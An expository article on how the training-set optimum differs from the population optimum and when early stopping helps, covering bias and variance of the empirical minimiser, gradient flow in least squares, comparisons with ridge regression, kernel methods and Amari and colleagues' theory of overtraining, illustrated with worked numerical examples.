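# The training-set optimum and the population optimum: how they differ and when to stop training

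## Two objectives, two minimisers

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit a set of examples. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores being better, and an optimiser searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss. But the examples are only a sample, and the model's users care about its average loss on new data. The parameters that minimise the average loss on the sample almost never minimise it on the distribution the sample came from. Many practitioners therefore stop training before the average loss on the sample reaches its minimum, which is called early stopping. Whether this helps depends on how the two sets of parameters differ. Some of the difference is due to chance in which examples were drawn, but some can be systematic, meaning that it persists when averaged over possible samples.

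### Definitions

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, set out the two objectives in the standard way. Examples z₁, …, zₙ come independently from a distribution P, and ℓ(θ; z) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the example z. The training loss is the average over the fixed training set:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

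The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], where z follows P

Formal treatments call L̂ the empirical risk and L the population risk. The training optimum, θ̂, minimises L̂. The population optimum, θ⋆, minimises L within the model class, but it may not match the real relation. If that relation is curved and the class contains only straight lines, θ⋆ is the straight line with the lowest population loss. The excess loss of a model θ is L(θ) − L(θ⋆).

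The population optimum is fixed, but the learner cannot compute it because P is unknown. The learner can compute the training optimum, but it is random because it depends on the sample. Another n examples from the same P would give a slightly different surface L̂, with its lowest point somewhere else. A claim that the training optimum is "biased" or "too large" is therefore about an average over possible training sets, and a single run cannot settle it.

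A difference between the optima is systematic if it remains after that averaging. The optima can differ systematically in location, value and length, independently of one another, although the word "overfitting" is easily applied to all three. They differ in location if the average of θ̂ is not θ⋆. They differ in value if the minimum training loss, L̂(θ̂), is on average lower than the minimum expected loss, L(θ⋆). They differ in length if θ̂ is on average further from zero than θ⋆, as measured by the sum of the squared parameters. Length matters for stopping because optimisers often start at or near zero, so if the training optimum is too long, they reach it by going too far.

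### Estimating a mean from ten draws

The smallest useful example has one parameter. Ten numbers come from a distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, the model predicts a single number θ for every draw, and the loss is the squared error (θ − x)². Writing x̄ for the average of the ten draws and s² for their average squared distance from x̄, the two objectives are

L̂(θ) = (θ − x̄)² + s²

L(θ) = (θ − μ)² + 1

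Both are parabolas of the same shape. The training optimum is x̄ and the population optimum is μ.

The location of the training-set optimum, x̄, is unbiased because its average over training sets is exactly μ. Its variance is 1/10, so it is typically about 0.32 away from μ, and it falls above μ as often as below if the draws are symmetric.

The minimum training loss is, on average, lower than the expected loss at any θ. At the true mean, the training loss averages 1.0, which is also the lowest expected loss any θ can achieve. The formula for L̂ splits that 1.0 into the average of (μ − x̄)², which is 0.1, and the average of s², which must then be 0.9. Since s² is the training loss at x̄, the minimum training loss averages 0.9. The expected loss at x̄ is 1 + (x̄ − μ)², which averages 1.1, so the training loss at x̄ underestimates it by 0.2 on average.

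The estimate also tends to be too long. The average of x̄² is μ² + 0.1, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. This excess hardly matters in one dimension, but it adds up over parameters. With 100 separate means, each equal to 0.5 and each estimated from ten draws, the true squared length is 25 and the average estimated squared length is 35. If the draws are normal, nearly every training set gives a vector that is too long, even though the estimate of each coordinate is unbiased.

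The 0.1 in the value, the excess loss and the squared length is in each case the variance of x̄. The scatter of the training optimum has no preferred direction, but it still produces systematic differences in curved functions of the parameters, including the loss and the squared length. The fact that an estimate is unbiased is therefore no argument for training to the end. *Bias in parametric estimation* (Kosmidis, 2013), a review of methods for removing location bias, shows the weakness of unbiasedness with an estimator that keeps the first draw and ignores the rest. That estimator is also unbiased, but its expected loss in the example averages 2.0.

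### The minimum training loss is too low for any model

The shortfall in value does not depend on squared loss or on having one parameter. It takes two lines to prove:

L̂(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ⋆) on every training set, because θ̂ minimises L̂.

Averaging over training sets, E[L̂(θ̂)] ≤ E[L̂(θ⋆)] = L(θ⋆).

The last equality holds because θ⋆ does not depend on the sample, so its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. This argument does not apply to the training optimum, because the optimiser chose it using the same examples on which its training loss is computed.

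Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved the inequality for planning problems under uncertainty, such as where to position a fleet of trucks before the day's orders are known. Their proof assumes neither convexity nor smoothness, so it covers neural networks as well as averages. They attribute the inequality to "inside information", because a plan that has to cope only with the sampled cases can exploit them. They also showed that the shortfall never grows as examples are added. This is because the training loss on n + 1 examples is the average of the n + 1 training losses that leave one example out, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima.

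How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on the problem. In the mean example it is 1/n, so 100 draws bring the average minimum up to 0.99. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, shows that the shortfall falls only as 1/√n if several quite different solutions tie for the lowest expected loss, because one of them will look best in the sample by luck. Near-ties can also make the shortfall large. In the numerical experiments in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), the shortfall faded slowly in many cases of interest and could still be significant at large sample sizes.

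None of this gives a reason to stop early. If the minimum training loss is too low, the training loss is a poor measure of model quality near its minimum, but θ̂ could still be the best model anyone could get from the data.

### Scatter and bias in large samples

For a smooth model with a single population optimum, a short expansion shows how far away the training optimum tends to land. At θ̂ the slope of the training loss is zero. Let g be the slope of the training loss at θ⋆, and H the curvature of the expected loss there (its matrix of second derivatives). To a first approximation the training loss near θ⋆ is a bowl with curvature H and slope g, and the bottom of that bowl lies at

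θ̂ − θ⋆ ≈ −H⁻¹g

The slope g is an average of n independent terms, one per example, whose expectation is zero because θ⋆ minimises the expected loss. It is therefore of order 1/√n, has no preferred sign, and is approximately normal when n is large. The same holds for the displacement of the optimum. Shapiro lists the usual conditions: a single minimiser, an expected loss that is twice differentiable there, and strictly positive curvature in every direction. The rate is slow, since one more correct digit requires a hundred times as many examples.

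A location bias appears only at the next order. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2017) carries the expansion one step further for maximum likelihood, where the loss is minus the log-probability of the data, and finds two sources of bias. First, the curvature of the training loss is noisy, and its noise can be correlated with the noise in the slope. Second, the loss may be steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so that equal pushes left and right produce unequal displacements. Either effect multiplies two quantities of order 1/√n, and such products need not average to zero, so the bias is of order 1/n for a fixed model, or p/n with p parameters. In the mean example both sources vanish, because every draw contributes the same curvature and a parabola is symmetric.

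With ten thousand examples and a few parameters, the scatter is about one part in a hundred and the bias is about one in ten thousand, so the bias is negligible. It begins to matter once p approaches √n. Fernández-Val and Weidner work out a case where a nominal 95% confidence interval then covers the true value less than 83% of the time, no matter how large the sample is.

The bias can be much larger in small samples, and it can vary widely between parameters. Kosmidis fitted a model with 12 parameters to 32 measurements of gasoline yield, then simulated 50,000 data sets from the fitted model and refitted each one. The regression coefficients had biases of 0.01 or less, but the estimates of the precision parameter, whose true value in the simulation was about 440, were about 300 too high on average. Kosmidis also points out that location bias depends on how the model is parameterised. For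 example, the usual sample variance is unbiased for the variance, but its square root is biased for the standard deviation. The shortfall in value doesn't depend on the parameterisation, because relabelling the parameters doesn't change any loss.

The 1/n rate for the bias requires a smooth loss. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample built on a fair coin, with an expected loss of θ²/2 to the right of zero and θ² to the left. The minimum is at zero, where the curvature changes abruptly. When 100 tosses split 55 to 45, the training optimum is about +0.09 or −0.05, depending on which side of the coin comes up more often. Both splits are equally likely, so the average training optimum lies to the right of zero by an amount of order 1/√n, the same order as the scatter. Zhang and colleagues call the case pathological, and under mild conditions it does not arise in ordinary linear and logistic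 regression.

The expansion also generalises the losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the mean example. Let C be the covariance of the slope contributed by a single example. The average excess loss of the training optimum is then about tr(H⁻¹C)/2n, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the minimum training loss is on average below L(θ⋆) by about the same amount. In the example H is 2 and C is 4, so both differences are 0.1. The full gap, tr(H⁻¹C)/n, is the correction in Takeuchi's information criterion of 1976. For well-specified least squares it reduces to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, as *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) notes, if the loss is half the squared error divided by the noise variance. The same paper warns that for deep networks the assumptions mostly fail and the parameter count predicts the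 gap poorly. Takeuchi's fuller version may do better for these networks. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) found that it tracks the gap well in networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters during training.

No stopping rule can improve on the training optimum's population loss by more than the excess loss. For a smooth model with few parameters (p) and many examples (n), the excess loss is of order p/n.

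### Gradient descent as a path

So far the optimiser has played no part, as if the training optimum simply appeared. In practice an optimiser travels to it. Gradient descent begins at some θ₀, often zero, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the training loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L̂(θₜ)

Here ∇L̂ is the slope of the training loss and η is the step size. The successive points form a path from θ₀ towards the training optimum, and early stopping means keeping a point on that path. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for convex, smooth losses and small enough steps, no step increases the distance to the training optimum. No such guarantee exists for the population optimum, which the path may approach for a while and then move away from.

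In the mean example the path is a straight line from 0 to x̄, and with η = 0.05 each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Suppose the true mean is 0.5 and the ten draws average 0.8. After nine steps θ is 0.49, and the remaining steps raise the excess loss from almost zero to 0.09. If the draws had averaged 0.2, every step would have helped, and stopping after nine would have left an excess loss of 0.14 instead of the 0.09 at the end of the path. Stopping early therefore lowers the excess loss by 0.09 in the first case and raises it by about 0.05 in the second. We cannot tell which case has occurred, but stopping early is still worthwhile if it lowers the excess loss on average, and for least squares one can prove that a stopping point that does so always exists.

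*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, by Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, describes the general situation using two gradient descent paths that start at the same point θ₀, which does not depend on the sample, and then separate. One path descends the expected loss, which nobody can compute, and converges to the target. The other descends the training loss and, in the very flexible function classes the paper studies, usually converges to a function that fits the sample exactly but has large errors elsewhere. At any step, the error of the training-loss path is at most the distance from the expected-loss path to the target plus the gap between the two paths. The distance shrinks with training and the gap tends to grow, so their sum can be smallest partway through training.

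The best stopping time is the point on a run where the expected loss is lowest. A simulation can show this point directly. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) ran gradient descent on 972 examples with 3,888 input dimensions and a tenth of the labels flipped. The training loss has no finite minimiser in this setting. Because they had chosen the data distribution, they could compute the true error rate at each step. It fell at first, then rose as the classifier came closer to fitting every label, including the flipped ones.

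### The held-out set

The distribution of real data is unknown, so the expected loss is usually estimated on a held-out set, also called a validation set, of examples that the learner keeps out of training and uses only for this purpose. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the standard procedure, which is to compute the held-out loss during training, stop when it begins to rise, and keep the parameters that gave the lowest held-out loss.

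Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) published a complete log of a training run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*. They held out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and used the rest to train a small convolutional network to sort photographs into ten classes. Training lasted ten epochs, or full passes through the training examples.

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
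|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.806 | 1.500 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 66.9% |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 73.4% |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.773 | 74.8% |
| 7 | 0.299 | 0.866 | 74.5% |
| 9 | 0.160 | 1.126 | 73.6% |

The training loss falls at every epoch, while the held-out loss follows the U shape usually associated with overfitting and reaches its minimum at epoch 4. The held-out loss rises at epoch 5 but falls nearly back to that minimum at epoch 6, so a rule that reacts to the first increase is reacting partly to noise. These losses come from one run with one random seed, so the exact epoch of the minimum should not carry much weight.

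Between epochs 4 and 9, the held-out loss rises by 46% while accuracy barely changes. Erkek and colleagues explain that the network gets about as many images wrong as before but assigns higher probabilities to its wrong answers, which increases the loss sharply. When to stop training therefore depends on which measure one cares about.

The lowest held-out loss on such a curve also slightly underestimates the expected loss, on average. For one model fixed in advance, the held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. But the minimum over ten epochs is again a minimum over noisy averages, so the two-line proof for the training loss applies here too. With ten candidates and 5,000 images the effect is small, but it is why *Deep Learning for Physicists* requires the final estimate to come from a separate test set that plays no part in choosing the epoch.

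## Least squares: an unbiased optimum that is still worth stopping short of

Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1993) showed in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning* that training should not always run to the limit, even in least squares with an unbiased training optimum. The training optimum is an unbiased estimate of the population optimum when the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise that averages zero, and the inputs are varied enough to determine every parameter. Gradient descent with small steps then reaches the training optimum from any start. A few lines of algebra show why stopping earlier can be better and how much it can gain, which depends on how far from the population optimum training begins, compared with the size of the noise.

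### One direction at a time

Suppose each label is y = x·θ⋆ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. For now the n inputs stay fixed, and only the noise differs between one training set and another. The training loss is then a bowl with elliptical contours. Along the axes of the ellipses it splits into separate parabolas, one per parameter, which do not affect each other. (The axes are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, where X is the matrix of inputs.) Each axis has a curvature s, the eigenvalue, which is the mean square of the inputs along that axis and half the second derivative of the loss. Where the inputs vary a lot, s is large and the data determine the parameter well. Where they hardly vary, s is small and the data say little about it. Along one axis the training optimum θ̂ misses θ⋆ by a random amount with mean zero and variance

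v = σ²/(ns)

The mean of ten draws is the case s = 1, σ² = 1 and n = 10.

It is easiest to follow gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, where a continuous time t replaces the count of steps. (For squared error, t is twice the step size times the number of steps.) The slope along an axis is proportional to the remaining distance to θ̂, so that distance decays exponentially:

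θ(t) = θ̂ + exp(−st)·(θ₀ − θ̂)

Subtracting θ⋆ from both sides gives

θ(t) − θ⋆ = exp(−st)·(θ₀ − θ⋆) + (1 − exp(−st))·(θ̂ − θ⋆)

The error at time t is thus what remains of the initial error plus the share of the noise that training has taken in so far. Let b be the distance from the start to θ⋆ along this axis. Squaring and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because θ̂ − θ⋆ averages zero:

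average squared error at time t = exp(−2st)·b² + (1 − exp(−st))²·v

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give this formula summed over all axes, for a start at zero. It requires no normal distribution, only noise with a constant variance and no correlation between examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time on average and the error at that time:

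best time = (1/s)·ln(1 + b²/v)

best error = b²v/(b² + v)

At its lowest, the average excess loss is always below both b², its value before training starts, and v, its value at the end of training. In the mean example with a true mean of 0.5 and a start at zero, b² is 0.25 and v is 0.1. The lowest value is then 0.071, and gradient descent reaches it after about twelve steps if each covers a tenth of the remaining distance.

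### Why some finite time always wins

Let r = exp(−st) be the fraction of the path still to travel. The average squared error is then

v − 2rv + r²(b² + v)

Near the end of training r is small, so the squared bias added by stopping early, which is proportional to r², is much smaller than the variance removed, which is roughly proportional to r. Stopping with 1% of the distance left removes about 2% of the variance and adds a squared bias of one ten-thousandth of b². A late enough stop therefore always helps, and the exact condition is that r is below 2v/(b² + v).

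As long as the labels contain some noise, a finite stopping time that beats the end of training exists for any starting point and any θ⋆, even when a model has many parameters and all its axes must stop at the same time. On each axis, every finite time after some threshold beats the end of training, so every finite time after the latest threshold beats it on all axes at once. If the labels contain no noise, v is zero and every step helps.

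The argument also covers the expected loss on new inputs. In the formula Ali and colleagues give for that loss, the reduction in variance is again first order and the bias second order, provided the training inputs determine every parameter. With more parameters than examples, some of the initial error never decays, and its interaction with the decaying part can also be first order, so interpolating least squares needs separate treatment.

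### Excess length and shrinkage

The first-order reduction in error arises because the training optimum is, on average, farther from the start than θ⋆ is. Its squared distance from the start along an axis averages b² + v, compared with b² for θ⋆, so moving back a little towards the start tends to bring the parameters closer to θ⋆.

In the example of 100 means, the true squared length was 25 and the estimated one averaged 35. Because all the curvatures are equal, gradient flow from zero multiplies the vector of sample means by a common factor that grows from 0 to 1. The best factor is 25/35, or about 0.71, which lowers the total average excess loss from 10 to 7.1. The resulting vector is shorter than the true one, with an average squared length of about 18. A factor of 0.85 would restore the correct average squared length, but the excess loss would be 7.7 because too much of the noise perpendicular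 to the true vector would remain.

The best factor depends on b, which the learner does not know. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed how to calculate a useful factor from the data when there are three or more means and the noise is normal with known variance. Their estimator multiplies the vector of p sample means by 1 − (p − 2)v/‖x̄‖², where ‖x̄‖² is the vector's squared length. Whatever the true means are, this estimator has a lower average total squared error than the unbiased estimate. When p = 100 and ‖x̄‖² = 35, the factor is 0.72, almost exactly the ideal one. Since gradient flow produces every factor between 0 and 1, the formula amounts to a stopping rule for this problem.

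With one or two means, no such estimator exists. For every true mean there is still a stopping time that beats the sample mean on average, but that time depends on the true mean, which is unknown, and no rule computed from the data does better than the sample mean across all true means.

For regression with unequal curvatures, Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proved the corresponding theorem in *Ridge Regression*. Ridge regression minimises the training loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of the parameter vector. Along each axis, the minimiser lies a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way from zero to the training optimum. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives a lower mean squared error than least squares. The reasoning is the same as for a late stop, because a small penalty reduces variance by about 2λv/s and adds about λ²b²/s² in squared bias. They were concerned with non-orthogonal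 predictors, such as two nearly identical measurements, for which s is close to zero and v is very large along some axis.

### Two directions with one stopping time

Consider two axes, a steep one with s = 1 and a shallow one with s = 0.1. Let b = 1 on both and σ²/n = 0.25. Then v is 0.25 on the steep axis and 2.5 on the shallow one. The excess loss weights the squared error on each axis by that axis's curvature, because an error along an axis where the inputs barely vary hardly affects the predictions.

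| Stopping time | Excess loss from the steep axis | Excess loss from the shallow axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| End of training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The best stopping time is ln 5, about 1.6, for the steep axis and 10·ln 1.4, about 3.4, for the shallow one. The best shared time is about 1.7, where the total excess loss is 0.278. Stopping each axis at its own best time would give 0.271, which is only slightly less.

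By time 1.7, the path has covered 82% of the distance to the training optimum on the steep axis and only 16% on the shallow one. This imbalance helps, because leaving the shallow parameter at its initial value adds 0.10 to the population loss, while fitting it completely adds 0.25. Gradient descent moves fastest along the steep axes, where the data are also least noisy. The exact stopping time matters little in this example, since any time from about 0.5 onwards beats full training.

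For more than one curvature there is no simple formula for the best shared time. Ali and colleagues tried to derive one and report that it is difficult, even for the average over many possible θ⋆. For a single run, a small step downhill on the training loss stops reducing the expected loss at the point where the gradients of the two losses are at right angles. In *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, Dodier replaced the expected loss with a held-out loss and showed that in a linear model the points that satisfy this condition usually form an ellipsoid. The training-set optimum and the held-out optimum both lie on its surface.

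### The effective size of a partly trained model

Wang and colleagues started from an observation about neural networks. If training stopped at the best moment, the size of the network made little difference to how well it generalised, as long as it was large enough to learn the examples. That seemed to contradict the usual advice to prefer the smaller of two models that fit equally well. To explain it, they defined an effective size that grows during training. In continuous time it is

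d(t) = sum over the axes of (1 − exp(−st))²

The excess loss at time t is then the remaining initial error, weighted by curvature, plus (σ²/n)·d(t). The effective size d(t) rises from 0 to p, the number of parameters, so the excess loss at the end of training is σ²p/n. In the example with two axes, d(t) is only 0.69 at the best shared stopping time. It reaches 1.4 at time 10, when the steep parameter counts fully and the shallow one about 40%.

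A large network can thus behave like a small one if training stops early. Extra parameters add variance only to the extent that training has moved them towards their noisy optimum, and those on very shallow axes barely move before training stops. For example, if the curvatures fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on without end, the model has infinitely many parameters, but its effective size at time t is close to √t, or about 10 at time 100.

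The gap between training loss and expected loss also grows during training. Wang and colleagues estimate it as 2σ²/n times the sum of 1 − exp(−st). At the end of training this becomes 2σ²p/n, the penalty in Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of different sizes. In the example, the estimated gap is about 0.49 at time 1.7 and 1.0 at the end. One could use the formula to compute a stopping time from data, but it requires the noise variance.

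Wang and Venkatesh (1994), in *Temporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks and other smooth losses. Close to θ⋆ the same formula holds, with the variance of the slope contributed by one example replacing the label noise. They point out that variance can still increase the population loss when the labels contain no noise, if the model cannot represent the true relation. Whatever the model leaves unexplained varies from example to example and has the same effect as noise, so the common description of overfitting as "fitting the noise" is incomplete.

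It is uncertain how far the extension applies. Dodier objected that the result of early stopping depends on the initial weights and the path training takes from them, whereas the large-sample theory describes only the neighbourhood of the optimum. A network may pass local minima and other irregular regions along that path, which the quadratic approximation leaves out.

### How the gain depends on the sample size

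On one axis, stopping at the best time lowers the average squared error by

v − b²v/(b² + v) = v²/(b² + v)

As n grows with the start and the model fixed, v shrinks as 1/n and b stays the same, so the gain is approximately v²/b² and shrinks as 1/n². The error shrinks only as 1/n, so early stopping removes a smaller and smaller fraction of it. A shared stopping time cannot do better, because its total gain is at most the sum of the gains on the separate axes.

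In the mean example with a true mean of 0.5, stopping at the best time removes 29% of the average excess loss with ten draws, 4% with 100 and 0.4% with 1,000. The best stopping time also rises, from about 12 steps to 31 and then 52. It grows as the logarithm of n, as Wang and colleagues found, so with more data the best training run is longer and the exact stopping point matters less. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* (1995) also finds that the gain is small in large samples, even for someone who knows the optimal stopping time.

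Wang and colleagues nevertheless derived a much larger gain. They concluded that stopping at the best point has the same effect as removing a fixed fraction of the parameters, which would make the gain of order 1/n and leave its relative size unchanged as the data grow. Their result differs because of where they assume training starts. In their analysis, the path first comes within a distance of order 1/√n of θ⋆ on every axis, and a second phase of training begins from that point. If training really started that close to θ⋆, at a point chosen without looking at the sample, b² would be a fixed multiple of v and the gain v²/(b² + v) would be a fixed fraction of v.

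But a path that starts far away has picked up most of the noise by the time it gets close, so early stopping can avoid little of it. Take 1,000 draws with a true mean of 0.5. By the time the leftover initial error has shrunk to about 0.03, the typical size of the noise, the path has covered 94% of the distance to the training optimum. The main formula in the 1994 paper applies only to starts within a distance of θ⋆ that shrinks as the sample grows. For a large initial error, Wang and Venkatesh write that the expected loss falls monotonically as the training loss falls. A gain of order 1/n² is smaller than the terms their expansion leaves out.

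The gain need not vanish if the number of parameters grows along with the data. Suppose that all p curvatures equal 1 and that a total squared distance B² is spread evenly over the axes. Then b² is B²/p on each, and the best stop removes a fraction

1/(1 + nB²/(pσ²))

of the excess loss. This depends on n only through the ratio n/p, so a model with a million parameters and ten million examples gains as much, in relative terms, as one with ten parameters and a hundred examples. The example of 100 means is of this kind: the relative gain is 29%, the same as for a single mean, because each mean has its own ten draws.

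Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, derived matching bounds on the best stopping time for random Gaussian inputs. With several times more examples than parameters, the best time is ln(1 + nB²/(pσ²)) up to constant factors, so training should stop earlier for a larger model and later for a larger data set. When they trained image classifiers on a data set with 20% label noise, wider networks reached their best point sooner. They also found that adding parameters moves the best time later if the model is given only some of the features that determine the label, because the missing features act as additional noise and adding parameters reduces it.

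### Early stopping compared with ridge regression

Early stopping and ridge regression both shrink the training optimum towards the start, and both shrink the shallow axes most. Ali and colleagues compared them by setting λ = 1/t. On each axis, ridge regression then leaves a fraction 1/(1 + st) of the initial error, and gradient flow leaves exp(−st), which is never larger. Gradient flow fits more of the noise, but the fraction it fits is at most 1.2985 times that of ridge regression, so its squared error from noise is at most 1.69 times as large. Because these bounds hold on every axis, the average squared error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every t, for any inputs and any θ⋆.

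The two methods' errors are closer when λ and t are each set to their best values. If θ⋆ has no preferred direction, the average error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 parameters the ratio was 1.004. Ridge regression does better here because it shrinks each axis by exactly the right amount when b is the same on every axis. In the two-axis example, b is the same on both axes, and ridge regression with λ = 0.25 has a total error of 0.271. Gradient flow could reach that total only with a separate stopping time for each axis.

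The order reverses if most of the initial error lies on the steep axes. With the same two curvatures and the same noise, but a start that is 3 away from θ⋆ on the steep axis and exactly right on the shallow one, the best ridge penalty gives an excess loss of about 0.34 and the best stopping time gives about 0.26. Ridge regression needs a small λ to remove a large error on the steep axis, which increases the error from noise on the shallow axis. Gradient flow removes the steep error exponentially fast, before the shallow parameter has moved much.

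This advantage can grow without limit. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the excess loss of early stopping and ridge regression on new inputs. Ali and colleagues had settled this case only on average over θ⋆ with no preferred direction. For a broad class of linear problems with a correctly specified model and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved that for any ridge penalty there is a stopping time whose excess loss is at most a constant times that of ridge. The constant may exceed 1.69, and the inputs have to satisfy stronger conditions than in the earlier result.

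The converse is false. When the curvatures fall as 1/i² and the signal lies mainly on the steepest axes, the worst-case excess loss of ridge regression shrinks no faster than n^(−4/5), even with the best penalty. For gradient descent, the exponent approaches −1 as the signal becomes more concentrated on those axes.

Wu and colleagues also found problems where gradient descent does poorly at every stopping time. Their example has one important axis and at least n² very shallow ones, so the model has far more parameters than examples. Gradient descent fits part of the signal along the shallow axes, which doesn't help on new inputs, and its excess loss shrinks no faster than n to the power −0.2 at any stopping time. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, achieves about (log n)/n on the same problems. Gradient descent fails even when the labels have no noise,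 so the failure isn't caused by stopping too late.

The link between time and penalty extends beyond squared error. Paik and colleagues show that, for any smooth convex loss, after T steps of size η starting from zero, the training loss plus a ridge penalty of weight 1/(4ηT) is no higher than the minimum of the training loss plus a ridge penalty of weight 1/(ηT). *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini, 2026) shows that some of the sharpest known error bounds for constrained least squares also hold for mirror descent with a suitable stop. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by measuring distance in other ways.

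### Kernel methods: infinitely many directions

In a kernel method, the predicted function is a weighted sum of similarity functions, one centred on each training input. Common kernels correspond to linear models with infinitely many parameters, whose curvatures fall towards zero, so the noise v = σ²/(ns) is unbounded on the shallowest axes. If the model can fit n noisy labels exactly, its effective size at the end of training is n, and its average squared error at the training inputs is σ², the full variance of the noise. Early stopping is therefore important for these models.

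Yao and colleagues derived a stopping time for this case from their comparison of the two paths. The slope of the training loss differs from that of the expected loss by an amount of order 1/√n, so each step can push the paths apart by at most about that much. After t steps the gap is at most of order t/√n. How quickly the expected-loss path approaches the target depends on the target's smoothness, which a number r describes. A larger r means that more of the target lies on the steep axes, and the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as t to the power −r. The two bounds balance at

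t = n^(1/(2r + 2))

With constant steps and 10,000 examples, this is 22 steps for r = 1/2 and 10 steps for r = 1. A smoother target calls for an earlier stop because the path reaches it sooner.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting error bound, n^(−r/(2r + 2)) in root mean square, is not the best possible. The formula for separate axes shows that it overestimates the gap between the paths. Since (1 − exp(−x))² is never more than x, the effective size is at most t times the sum of the curvatures, so the root-mean-square gap grows no faster than √(t/n), well below t/√n. Balancing this smaller gap against the same remaining distance gives a later stop, at n^(1/(2r + 1)), or 100 steps instead of 22 for r = 1/2. The error bound becomes n^(−r/(2r + 1)), the best possible rate without further assumptions about the kernel.

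This calculation assumes fixed inputs. With random inputs, the sample loss and the distribution loss have different axes, so the problem no longer splits into separate parabolas. Yao and colleagues call this the main obstacle to a sharper result, and later work largely overcame it. According to Wu and colleagues, when the curvatures fall as a power law, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time achieves the best possible rate at every level of smoothness, while ridge regression does so only up to r = 1. Beyond that, ridge regression's error bound stops improving even for smoother targets, because the initial error it leaves on a steep axis shrinks only in proportion to λ.

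## Small networks with ample data: when early stopping gains almost nothing

In least squares, some stopping time always beats full training on average, but the gain may be too small to matter. In 1995 Shun-ichi Amari, Noboru Murata, Klaus-Robert Müller, Michael Finke and Howard Yang calculated how large the gain can be for a small neural network with plenty of data. Their paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, is the main theoretical case against early stopping. They found that knowing the best stopping time for every run would reduce the error on new data only as much as removing half a parameter from the model. Using a held-out set to find that time would give worse results than training on all the examples to the end.

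### The assumptions

The network outputs probabilities, and the loss is minus the log-probability of the observed label. We assume that some parameter setting θ⋆ reproduces the true probabilities exactly, that the expected loss has positive curvature at θ⋆ in every direction, and that the number of examples n is much larger than the number of parameters p. The training optimum θ̂ is then approximately normally distributed around θ⋆. We also assume that training starts much farther from θ⋆ than θ̂ is, and that the last stretch of the training path is straight.

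In units that make the curvature 1 in every direction, the excess loss is half the squared distance from θ⋆, and each component of θ̂ − θ⋆ has variance 1/n. The squared distance between the optima therefore averages p/n, and the excess loss of the training optimum averages p/(2n).

The path of gradient descent depends on the units used for the parameters. If the curvatures in the original units differ, the path bends and makes its final approach along the axis with the least curvature. With a fixed number of parameters and enough data, that final approach is still straight, so the argument holds.

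Early training is highly nonlinear, so the training path may approach θ̂ from some directions more often than others. In the journal version, *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) explain that this does not matter because the error θ̂ − θ⋆ is equally likely to point in any direction. Its angle to a fixed line of approach therefore has the same distribution as its angle to a random one.

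### The sphere between the two optima

The best stopping point is the point on the path nearest to θ⋆. Suppose first that the path comes from θ⋆'s side. The nearest point is then where a line from θ⋆ meets the path at a right angle. By Thales's theorem, that point lies on the sphere whose diameter joins θ⋆ and θ̂, so the best time to stop is when the path enters this sphere.

If the path approaches θ̂ from the side opposite θ⋆, each step brings it closer to θ⋆, so training to the end is best. The path is equally likely to approach from either side.

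Let d be the distance between the optima and φ the angle at θ̂ between the path and the diameter. In the first case the best stopping point is d·sin φ away from θ⋆. For a random direction in p dimensions cos²φ averages 1/p, so the squared distance averages (p/n)(1 − 1/p), or (p − 1)/n. In the second case it averages p/n. Taking the mean of the two cases and halving it gives

average excess loss with perfect stopping = (p − ½)/(2n)

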